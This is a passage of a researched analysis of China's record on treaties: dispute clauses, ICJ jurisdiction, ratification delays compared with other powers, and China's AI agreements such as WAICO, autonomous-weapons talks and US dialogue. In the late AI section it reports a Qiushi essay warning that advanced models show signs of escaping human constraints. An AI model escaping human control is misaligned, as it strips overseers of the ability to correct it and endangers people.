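| Treaty | Subject | Could China decline and still join? | What China did | As the policy predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Trade | No | Accepted | Yes |
| WTO interim appeals | Trade | Yes, by staying out of the arrangement | Accepted | Yes |
| Recent trade and investment treaties | Trade and investment | Yes, in negotiation | Accepted | Yes |
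| Copyright | Economic | Yes | Accepted | Yes |
| Law of the sea, high seas | Mixed | Only on listed subjects | Excluded all listed subjects, accepted the rest | Yes |
| Terrorism and organised crime | Security | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| Weather, sea charts, patents | Technical and economic | Yes | Refused | No |
| Anti-Corruption Academy | Training | Yes | Refused | No |
| 1951 refugee convention | Human rights | No | Accepted | No |

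Most of the exceptions to the policy date from 1984 or earlier. The only clear one in the table since about 1990 is the academy, whose subject is at least close to crime. The policy therefore seems to describe the past three decades fairly well but the earlier period badly.

Subject matter affects whether China accepts binding rulings, even when it could opt out. The lack of an opt-out explains why China accepted them at the WTO, but it could have declined them for copyright and the interim appeals, and did not.

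A treaty on a sensitive subject that does not let states opt out of its court would be a harder test. The Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, comes closest. It allows no reservations. China took an active part in the negotiations but was one of seven states to vote against the statute, and it has never joined. But the court tries individuals and does not settle disputes between states, so China's decision there is only a rough guide to its decisions on other treaties.

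China also seems more willing to seek rulings on security matters when it is the complainant. In December 2022 it brought a WTO complaint against US export controls on advanced chips, which the United States defended on national security grounds.

### Sovereignty, distrust and the cost of losing

Submitting to a court means giving up control over the outcome, and since 1954 Chinese foreign policy has rested on principles that include mutual respect for territorial integrity and non-interference. Concern for sovereignty explains the 2006 declaration and the reservations to the human rights treaties well, but it explains China's trade commitments much less well. China revised more than 3,000 laws and regulations at the central level alone to meet WTO standards. Xiao, in *Chinese Perspectives on the Rule of Law in International Economic Law*, writes that China has concluded trade and investment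 treaties designed to constrain its own freedom to make policy. China could not have done this if it thought sovereignty ruled out binding judgments. The principle of consent does not require China to refuse a dispute clause either, since joining a treaty that contains one is itself consent.

Historical distrust is a better explanation for the 1970s. Foreign powers had imposed unequal treaties on China in the nineteenth century, and many in the Communist Party regarded international law as a Western construct. Moynihan also found that Chinese experts felt China lacked the lawyers to compete on equal terms. But the Republic of China had the same history and still accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946. The People's Republic itself later joined the WTO and the World Bank's investment arbitration centre in Washington, although both were also Western institutions.

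Distrust of the ICJ also should have faded as Chinese judges rose within it. The Court's president was Shi Jiuyong, from China, when China rejected its jurisdiction over disputes under the corruption convention in October 2005. Inexperience is a weak explanation for the same reason. China trained a generation of trade lawyers, and its WTO complaints rose from 15 in March 2017 to 22 by October 2021, yet it kept refusing the dispute clauses in crime treaties. The South China Sea case may have revived the distrust. China had named no arbitrator, so Shunji Yanai, the Japanese president of the law of the sea tribunal, appointed four of the five arbitrators, and Beijing complained about his role.

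What China could lose best explains why it accepts binding rulings on trade but not on territory. A Chinese participant at a 2016 meeting in Geneva, quoted by Moynihan, said that wins and losses balance out in trade, but "If you lose on territory, you do not gain something". A government that loses at the WTO can change the measure, pay compensation or accept retaliation, and it can win the next case. It has no comparable options after losing a ruling on an island, or on genocide in Xinjiang. China has taken part in advisory proceedings on questions close to its core interests, such as the ICJ's 2009 proceedings on Kosovo's declaration of independence, in which it faced no judgment against itself.

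Fear of losing cannot explain the reservations on weather stations or patents, where little was at stake. It also fits poorly with China leaving its sea boundaries open to arbitration from 1996 to 2006, though perhaps nobody in Beijing expected a neighbour to sue.

### Negotiation and mediation

Chinese participants at a 2016 meeting in Beijing attributed their country's caution partly to a culture that prefers discussion to confrontation in a lawsuit. China has since built an institution around this preference. The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), founded in Hong Kong in 2025, helps states, investors and companies reach settlements but does not impose them. IOMed's *Basic Documents* records that 47 states have signed its convention and 19 have joined. China is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

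IOMed acts only by mutual consent, given before or after a dispute arises, according to its *Scope of Cases*. States can also announce in advance which kinds of dispute they would not consider submitting. According to the convention's preamble, in a text from the Serbian parliament, joining does not oblige a state to submit any particular dispute. IOMed is also trying to find a place in the existing system. In September 2026 it attended UN talks on reforming investor arbitration as an observer, according to IOMed (2026).

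A preference for mediation fits China's handling of its borders. The Qing government turned down arbitration over Macao's boundaries in 1909, and in the 1960s Beijing rejected an Indian proposal to send their border dispute to an international tribunal. That preference fits poorly with China's declaration to IOMed, which excludes only its WTO disputes and so keeps them in a forum that issues binding rulings. China did not need to exclude territorial matters, as Venezuela, Myanmar and Cuba did, because it can refuse each case as it comes. China has also rejected non-binding procedures when others could start them. When it joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, it excluded compulsory conciliation. Outside trade and investment, then, China seems to object less to judges than to any procedure that another government can begin without China's agreement.

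None of these explanations accounts for China's refusal of the dispute clause for the Anti-Corruption Academy, a training institution near Vienna whose disputes could hardly threaten China. The refusal was probably habit. Once the foreign ministry had a standard sentence for declining dispute clauses, officials could include it by default, and someone who wanted to leave it out had to argue for accepting a court. On trade and investment, Chinese exporters and companies with investments abroad gave officials a reason to make that argument.

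## How does China's record compare with that of other major powers?

Chinese officials say their country has joined more than 600 international conventions and amendments. China has at least eight unratified signatures, and probably ten, which is few relative to that total. Six of the eight are more than five years old.

The table shows where five other powers stand on the six older treaties. These are the test ban, the ICCPR, an agreement on fish stocks that migrate or cross sea boundaries, a convention on when national courts can hear claims against foreign states, and two treaties on business disputes. One of the business treaties requires courts to respect the choice of court in a contract, and the other helps companies enforce settlements reached through mediation.

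| Treaty | China signed | United States | Russia | India | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Sept 1996 | Signed only | Signed only, since 2023 | Never signed | Ratified | Ratified |
| Fish stocks | Nov 1996 | Ratified | Ratified | Acceded | Ratified | Ratified |
| ICCPR | Oct 1998 | Ratified | Ratified | Acceded | Ratified | Acceded |
| State immunity | Sept 2005 | Never signed | Signed only | Signed only | Signed only | Ratified |
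| Choice of court | Sept 2017 | Signed only | Never signed | Never signed | Acceded | Bound through the EU |
| Mediation | Aug 2019 | Signed only | Never signed | Signed only | Signed only | Never signed |

For four of the six treaties that China has signed but not ratified, at least one other major power is in the same position. A status table from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, shows that China, India and the United States all signed the mediation convention on 7 August 2019 and that none has ratified it. Mauritius was only the 18th of 60 signatories to ratify it when it did so in August 2026, according to UNCITRAL's *Mauritius ratifies the Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2026). China and the United States were also among five signatories that had not ratified the choice of court convention by November 2025, according to *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements*,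 published by HCCH, the Hague organisation that drafts such treaties.

Half of the 28 signatories to the UN convention on state immunity have yet to ratify it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property*. The convention has 25 parties and needs 30 to enter into force. China has not ratified it, but a Chinese law in force since January 2024 adopts much of its substance, including letting courts hear commercial claims against foreign governments.

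China is the only one of the six powers that has signed but not ratified the ICCPR and the fish stocks agreement. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement for the implementation of the provisions of the United Nations Convention* shows that 12 of the agreement's 59 signatories have not joined it, and China is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Articles 21 and 22 let inspectors from one state board another state's fishing boats on the high seas and, in exceptional cases, use force. When it signed, China declared that inspectors could use force only against crew members who violently obstructed them. Article 42 forbids reservations, so China cannot join the agreement while excluding the boarding rules.

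That looks like the objection to outside inspectors that China raised in the test ban talks. But China belongs to the fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific, which has run a boarding scheme since 2006, so its objection can't be absolute. It may depend on who writes the inspection rules.

Two of China's signatures are too recent to count as delays. China signed the cybercrime convention in October 2025. On 26 October 2026, it and 25 other states signed the UN convention on negotiable cargo documents, which covers transport papers that traders can use to raise finance. Xinhua's *La Chine et 25 autres pays signent la Convention des Nations Unies* (2026) reports that China initiated this convention and that its vice-minister of commerce promised to work with the other signatories to complete domestic approval as soon as possible.

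The two probable additions are a protocol on tobacco smuggling and a convention on claims against ships. China was among the first 12 states to sign the protocol, in January 2013, according to KFF's *12 Countries Sign U.N. Treaty To Fight Illegal Tobacco Trade*, and appears not to have ratified it since. vLex's *International Convention on Maritime Liens and Mortgages, 1993* lists China as a participant in the shipping convention, but LegaCarta's *International Convention on Maritime Liens and Mortgages* does not list a Chinese ratification.

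### How long China takes to ratify

China has also signed and ratified many treaties. The next table covers 13 of them, chosen because their signature and ratification dates are well documented. The Paris dates come from AMPEID, a health policy database. The dates for the climate and biodiversity conventions come from WIPO's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* and *Convention on Biological Diversity*. The ratification dates for the economic covenant and the convention on discrimination against women come from *China Ratification History*.

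| Treaty | Signed | Ratified | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against women | July 1980 | Nov 1980 | 4 months |
| Paris Agreement | Apr 2016 | Sept 2016 | 4 months |
| Climate change | June 1992 | Jan 1993 | 7 months |
| Biological diversity | June 1992 | Jan 1993 | 7 months |
| Torture | Dec 1986 | Oct 1988 | 1 year 10 months |
| Corruption | Dec 2003 | Jan 2006 | 2 years 1 month |
| High seas | Sept 2023 | Dec 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
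| Organised crime | Dec 2000 | Sept 2003 | 2 years 9 months |
| Economic and social rights | Oct 1997 | Mar 2001 | 3 years 5 months |
| Chemical weapons | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Beijing Convention (aviation) | Sept 2010 | Oct 2022, decision only | 12 years 2 months |
| Law of the sea | Dec 1982 | June 1996 | 13 years 6 months |
| Firearms protocol | Dec 2002 | Dec 2023 | 21 years |

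The median delay is two years and three months, and delays range from about four months to 21 years. The mean is five years because three very slow ratifications pull it up. WAICO is at the fast end because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved its founding agreement less than four months after the signing.

The firearms protocol, which supplements the organised crime convention, is the most instructive of the slow cases. China took no visible step towards ratification for almost twenty years after signing. In September 2022 the foreign ministry said that domestic procedures were under way and presented ratification as a key step in carrying out President Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative, according to Global Times' *China is ramping up ratifying Firearms Protocol* (2022). The Standing Committee voted to ratify on 24 October 2023, according to the Chinese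 Foreign Ministry's *The NPC Standing Committee Ratified the UN Firearms Protocol* (2023), and China deposited the instrument of ratification that December.

Once China's leadership had a diplomatic use for the protocol, the formal steps took about 15 months. China told the other parties that its own gun laws were already stricter than the protocol, so a conflict with domestic law is unlikely to have caused the delay. Evidently, a country can ratify a treaty long after signing it, even if the treaty has not changed.

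### Why the median is too low

A median of completed ratifications leaves out the treaties that China has signed but not ratified, and those have the longest waits. Until December 2023, for example, the firearms protocol would not have appeared in the table, and the longest delay shown would have been 13 and a half years.

Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored. Nobody knows how long China will take to ratify the ICCPR, but it has already taken more than 28 years, which is long enough to rank it against the other treaties and calculate a median. Adding the six older unratified signatures to the 13 treaties above raises the median to four years and three months. Adding the two probable cases as well raises it to more than seven years.

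These higher figures overstate the delay, because China has ratified far more than 13 treaties after signing them, while the list of its old unratified signatures is probably close to complete. The true median is between two and seven years, and likely closer to two.

The firearms protocol allows a fairer comparison with other states, because all its signatories faced the same text. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol against the illicit manufacturing of and trafficking in firearms* lists 52 signatories, of which 45 have ratified. They took a median of four years and two months, which rises to four years and nine months if the seven that have not ratified are included. China took the longest of the 45, but Germany and Luxembourg each took more than 19 years and India took eight. Japan, which signed on the same day as China, still has not ratified, and neither have Britain, Canada and Australia.

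These dates also allow a rough test of whether large countries ratify more slowly. Fourteen countries in the G20, the group of large economies, signed the firearms protocol, and their median wait to ratify was about 11 years, counting those still waiting. The median for the other 37 countries that signed was about four years. The fish stocks agreement shows no such gap. Both groups had a median of roughly seven and a half years, partly because EU members ratified together in December 2003. The gap on the firearms protocol may therefore have more to do with its subject than with how powerful the countries are. Waits of several years were ordinary under both treaties.

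### The treaties China never signs

Signed treaties are not a random sample of the treaties China could have joined. It often stays away from the start. It never signed the Rome Statute or the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. (The United States, Russia and India have not joined the mine ban either.)

China sometimes accedes to a treaty without having signed it, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. According to Wu in the South China Morning Post, China took part in the negotiations but was one of 23 states that abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the text in 2013. The Standing Committee voted to join in June 2020. That seven-year gap is about as long as a slow ratification, but a table of delays between signature and ratification would omit it because China never signed the treaty.

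Accession was also the only way to join many older treaties, because their signing periods had closed before Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971. China acceded to the Antarctic Treaty, for example, in June 1983, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

China's rate of ratification after signing is a biased measure of its general willingness to join treaties. It overstates that willingness by leaving out the many treaties China disliked and did not sign, and understates it by leaving out China's accessions. These errors will not cancel out exactly, and measuring them would require a list of every treaty that was open to China.

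Published lists of treaty commitments can also mislead. *Multilateral Treaties* (2021), which compares Chinese and American commitments, has a single column of dates for each country under the heading of accession or entry into force. For the test ban treaty, it gives 24 September 1996 for both countries, but that is the date they signed. A reader who counted every dated entry as a treaty in force would wrongly include this one, which neither country has ratified.

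### How delay arises elsewhere

A table built from China's unratified signatures is bound to make China look worst, because it omits treaties that China has joined and other powers have not. The United States has signed but never ratified the economic and social covenant, the biodiversity convention and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all of which China has joined. Both countries signed the convention on discrimination against women on the same day in July 1980. China ratified it that November, and the United States still has not.

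The American delay comes from the Senate. Under the constitution a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve, so 34 of the 100 can block it if all attend. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on disability rights, five votes short of two-thirds. Presidents and Senate leaders usually avoid such defeats by not holding a vote, as they have done with most of the treaties above. A treaty doesn't lapse when a new Congress begins, so it can stay pending for decades. In 1949 President Truman submitted a labour convention on the freedom to organise, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

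Countries sometimes leave treaties unratified for reasons other than opposition to their substance. *Letters Blogatory*, a blog on cross-border litigation, expressed hope that China's signature of the choice of court convention would help the United States overcome its "Byzantine politics" over the same treaty. Nine years later, neither country has ratified it.

US presidents can bypass the Senate by treating an agreement as one they may accept on their own authority. Barack Obama did this with the Paris Agreement, and the United States joined on 3 September 2016, the day China ratified. Later presidents withdrew from it, rejoined and withdrew again, while China has remained a party.

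In practice, the two systems differ in how much outsiders can see. A foreign government that wants American ratification can count likely votes in the Senate, read senators' objections and wait for an election. In China, a treaty can stall without a recorded vote or a stated reason. The Standing Committee hardly ever votes a treaty down, so a treaty that reaches a vote is almost certain to be approved.

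Russia has twice abandoned a treaty it had signed. It signed the Rome Statute in 2000 and announced in 2016 that it would not join. It also signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investment, in 1994, applied it provisionally, and said in 2009 that it would never ratify it. In 2014 a tribunal held that the treaty's protections had applied during the provisional period and ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. China's old unratified signatures do not carry this risk, because China does not apply those treaties provisionally.

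India's closest parallel to China's unratified signature of the ICCPR is the Convention against Torture, which India signed in October 1997 but has not ratified. China ratified that convention in 1988. Successive Indian governments have said the country must first pass a law against torture, and a bill to do so lapsed in 2014. So long waits for domestic law to change are not confined to one-party states, though India did join the ICCPR in 1979.

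### Six powers and the International Court of Justice

Asian states rarely appear before the ICJ. Only three of the 28 parties to cases pending in March 2023 were Asian states, according to Webb (2024) in *The International Court of Justice and Its Role in the Peaceful Settlement*.

The table shows each power's general position, and whether it accepts the Court under two human rights treaties.

| State | General compulsory jurisdiction | Genocide convention | Racial discrimination convention |
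|---|---|---|---|
| China | Disowned the old declaration in 1972 | Reserved | Reserved |
| United States | Accepted in 1946, ended in 1986 | Reserved | Reserved |
| India | Accepts, with wide exceptions | Reserved | Reserved |
| Russia | Never accepted | Dropped its reservation in 1989 | Dropped its reservation in 1989 |
| France | Ended in 1974 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Britain | Accepts, with exceptions | Accepts | Accepts |

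France withdrew its declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in January 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court had ordered France to avoid tests that spread fallout over the two countries while the cases continued, but France refused to appear and went on testing.

The United States ended its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction because of a case that Nicaragua brought in 1984, accusing it of supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States stopped taking part when the Court decided that it could hear the case, gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its acceptance, and lost on the merits in June 1986. It later withdrew from two optional protocols that let states sue over consular and diplomatic relations, each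 time after another party had used the protocol to sue it.

Britain is the only permanent member that still accepts general jurisdiction, but it too has restricted its acceptance after being sued. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued it for allegedly failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. The Court dismissed the case in 2016, and a few months later Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent. India excludes disputes with members of the Commonwealth, and the Court relied on that exception to dismiss a case that Pakistan brought in 1999 over a naval aircraft India had shot down. But India itself sued Pakistan in 2017 over access to an Indian prisoner, relying on the consular protocol, and largely won.

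Russia is the most useful contrast with China. The Soviet Union had reserved against the ICJ clauses in several human rights treaties, much as China later did. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government withdrew those reservations as part of its opening to the West. Georgia sued Russia under the racial discrimination convention in 2008, but the Court found that it had no jurisdiction. Ukraine sued in 2017 under that convention and the one on terrorist financing, and in 2024 the Court upheld a small part of its claims. In March 2022, in another case Ukraine brought under the genocide convention, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, but Russia ignored the order. This history gives Beijing a strong reason to keep all its reservations.

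When the United States ratified the conventions on organised crime and corruption, it opted out of the same paragraphs on ICJ jurisdiction as China did. France accepts the Court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention but opted out of it under the torture convention.

The major powers differ on dispute settlement in the firearms treaty. China declined Article 16(2), which provides for arbitration and then the ICJ, when it ratified the treaty. It has now declined 26 of the 29 dispute settlement clauses it could have. Algeria, Cuba, Laos and several others also declined Article 16(2). The Dutch Treaty Database shows no reservation by India, and France's declarations deal only with antique guns and the marking of weapons, so both countries accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction.

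### Ordinary and unusual

Other major powers do much the same as China in most respects. Signing a commercial law treaty and not ratifying it for years is common, even among small states. Three of the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council also decline to accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States and India, like China, have reservations to the dispute settlement clauses of the conventions on genocide and racial discrimination.

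China is the only one of the six powers that has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, and the same is true of the fish stocks agreement. The United States, often the slowest of the six to ratify, ratified the fish stocks agreement within nine months of signing it. One possible explanation is that both treaties would let outsiders examine conduct that China prefers to examine itself, although China's membership of the Pacific fisheries commission weakens that explanation for fishing.

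France and the United States withdrew their acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after other states sued them, and Britain narrowed its acceptance for the same reason. By contrast, China has refused jurisdiction since 1972, though it has never been a party to a case. Its refusal is therefore a settled policy rather than a reaction to a defeat, which makes it less likely to change with a new leader or friendlier judges. Even a settled policy can change, as the Soviet Union's did, but that took a government that was remaking its whole foreign policy.

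## What has China done so far with agreements on AI?

The agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only treaty devoted to AI that China is known to have signed and ratified. China proposed the organisation and will host it in Shanghai, so it did not have to decide whether to accept a text written by other governments.

### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang first proposed the organisation in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* dates the proposal to 26 July. Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. By comparison, the test ban treaty took more than two and a half years to negotiate. Elgeldina's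 *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reports that Kazakhstan opened the draft to public comment until 15 July. Kazakhstan's minister signed the next day, so the comments are very unlikely to have changed anything.

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November China counted 38 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and all EU members are not among them, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website.

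The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, 113 days after the signing. Its one-sentence decision identifies the agreement by the date and place of signature and approves it. Unlike the committee's 2005 decision on the corruption convention, it contains no reservation or declaration.

Three days after the vote, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that this showed its firm commitment to getting the organisation started, according to Xinhua. The organisation was not yet operating. Neither his remarks nor the decision mentions the deposit of an instrument, the step that normally binds a state. That step may be a formality here, because China itself appears to keep the treaty's records. When Russia accepted the agreement later that month, Russia's government told its foreign ministry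 to notify China, according to the news agency Tatar-inform.

### What members take on

According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI and its "healthy, orderly development". Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that Article 5(1) provides for two main organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and that Article 6(1) covers the Council's role in taking decisions. The Kazakh draft limited the members' joint work to civilian purposes, so that work appears to exclude military AI.

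State broadcaster CCTV described WAICO's planned work a few days after the signing. The first priority is to help developing countries build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO is also meant to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, and to support the UN's development goals and its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 political declaration. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software.

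CCTV called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation. It said that joining would not affect a member's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. That wording leaves room for constraints considered necessary, but these accounts don't mention any, such as inspections, penalties, or limits on training or releasing models.

Other members have also treated the agreement as a light commitment. Kazakhstan's AI ministry expected no negative legal consequences from it. The minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the agreement three weeks after signing his country up to Pax Silica, a US-backed initiative on AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

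Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, accepted the WAICO agreement by government decree, according to the broadcaster Vesti. Russia's 1995 law on international treaties requires parliament to ratify any treaty that transfers some of the state's powers to an international organisation or makes that organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. By using a decree, the government implied that the agreement does neither.

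In a discussion published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, one contributor says the organisation was built to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance, but calls it "more aspirational than impactful" so far. Another doubts that setting norms is its main purpose. Its work on technical standards could eventually affect what companies build, but members would adopt those standards voluntarily and would not be bound by them as they would by a treaty limit.

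### Disputes, reservations and withdrawal

According to CCTV, the agreement covers WAICO's aims, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, among other matters. Neither CCTV nor the foreign ministry explains how members settle disputes, whether they can make reservations, how they withdraw or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. Its terms on these points are therefore unknown here.

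The lack of a Chinese reservation to an agreement does not show whether China is willing to accept compulsory arbitration. China may have accepted it, but the agreement may also have no dispute clause, have one that applies only with the parties' consent, or ban reservations.

China's record with other founding agreements only slightly narrows the possibilities. China declined the dispute article in the Anti-Corruption Academy's agreement, which others had drafted. It also attached a condition to the convention of the mediation organisation in Hong Kong, even though that organisation was its own project. But a sponsor can also keep an unwelcome clause out of the draft, so that it doesn't need to file anything.

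### Why quick ratification is weak evidence

WAICO gives China a headquarters in Shanghai and a leading role among developing countries, in return for obligations that look slight. President Xi Jinping had also announced its creation himself, at the July conference in Shanghai, so a long delay in the legislature would have embarrassed him. A treaty that limited AI, by contrast, would require China to give something up, perhaps by capping the computing power used to train a model or by letting foreigners inspect its data centres.

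China's speed was not exceptional either. Russia accepted the agreement only 12 days after China's vote, and few people would take that as a sign that Russia is ready for binding limits on AI. China had been just as quick with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also proposed and hosts. It signed the bank's founding agreement in June 2015 and approved it that November.

The vote to ratify WAICO is only weak evidence that China is open to binding limits on AI, because almost any Chinese government would have ratified this agreement quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a government open to such limits would have a 95 percent chance of ratifying within four months, and a government opposed to them a 90 percent chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the vote should afterward put the chance that China is open to limits at just over 51 percent.

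A slow ratification would have been much more informative, because it would have needed an explanation. The vote does show that the Standing Committee can ratify an AI agreement in under four months when the leadership wants it to, so if a later treaty goes unratified for years, a crowded legislative calendar will not be a good explanation.

### The Council of Europe's convention

China has not signed the other AI treaty open for signature, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that the EU, Israel and Georgia were among the first to sign, on 5 September 2024, that Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

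China's absence from the Council of Europe's AI convention is weak evidence of opposition to it, because China has not yet had the chance to join. The convention is open for signature only to the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it. China did not help to draft it, so it needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only once the convention is in force. A convention built on human rights and democracy would probably not attract Beijing anyway, given how long it has left the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights unratified.

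Georgia signed the European convention on the day it opened for signature and WAICO's agreement less than two years later, so the two treaties don't divide the world neatly into blocs.

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials consistently describe the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. WAICO is not a UN body, though its agreement invokes the UN Charter and China presents it as support for the UN's work. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can issue binding rules. China could therefore prefer the UN whether it wants a treaty or only further discussion.

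China has endorsed several political texts on AI. It joined the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. But it did not endorse the principles on military AI that about 60 states adopted in Seoul in September 2024. None of these documents is legally binding.

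Sovereignty has become more prominent in China's official position. In July 2026 China submitted a paper on cyber governance to a UN meeting in New York. According to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), the paper argued that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and its own path in developing AI. It also said that no country should have to take sides and that none should form exclusive technological arrangements. The last point is evidently aimed at US restrictions on chips and models.

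A treaty that applied the same limits to every state would be consistent with this position, since a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to a treaty. The conflict would come from a treaty that froze the American lead or let some states keep models that others could not build. China belongs to one treaty with unequal terms, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is one of the five states with privileged status under it.

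The same paper contains a more concrete proposal from China, for a global standard and system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. This is closer to oversight of AI systems than anything in the published accounts of WAICO. Tao and Sun do not report who would run the tests, or whether a foreign body could examine a Chinese model. The second question matters most, because China resisted outside inspection in the test ban and torture treaties.

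Official statements on the dangers of AI have varied with the audience. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of AI and a race between democratic and authoritarian states. According to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026), Guo replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. The next day a reporter asked him about calls from US technology leaders to slow AI down. He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before, but in Xinhua's account he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

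Two months later, in November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. Its essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to "Trump on superintelligence", a LessWrong post from the same month.

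The essay matters because a government could want a treaty to prevent loss of control even if it distrusted every other party. Officials who favour limits can now cite the Party's own journal. But *Qiushi* does not decide what China signs, and Chinese leaders have previously endorsed a goal without ratifying the treaty that serves it, most obviously with the nuclear test ban. Lim's title plausibly reconciles the essay with the rebuke to Amodei by suggesting that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't let Americans set the terms.

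### Autonomous weapons

China has supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in principle for about a decade. Talks on the issue take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a position paper for the convention's 2016 review conference, China backed a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the one that bans blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted a short protocol against using fully autonomous weapons, but it did not propose to ban their development.

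How much such a ban would cover depends on the definition, and China's is very narrow. A paper it submitted that same month gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They carry out the entire task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill without distinguishing between targets.
- They learn from their surroundings, and can expand their abilities beyond what humans expect.

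Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not switch off. A drone that picks its own targets but returns when ordered would fall outside the definition, so China could accept a ban on these terms and keep almost anything it is likely to build. Another Chinese paper, in 2022, divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The unacceptable weapons again had much the same five characteristics.

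China was also cautious at the UN General Assembly, where it abstained in December 2023 on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution, which passed by 152 votes to 4, mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

China's support for a protocol still has some value, since the United States and Russia have long opposed negotiating a binding treaty. But the talks under the weapons convention work by consensus, so China has been able to support a ban while other countries could be relied on to block it. Nobody can tell how China would act if those countries stopped blocking it.

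### Talks with the United States

China and the United States opened a separate track in 2026. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Washington in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". (The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence".)

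On 28 September a reporter suggested to Guo that this was closer to the American model of governance than to China's. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel but said China was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). He called those exchanges an inherent part of stable relations with Washington. That link also means a quarrel over chips or Taiwan could interrupt them.

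The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column "The AI arms race has a new front". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

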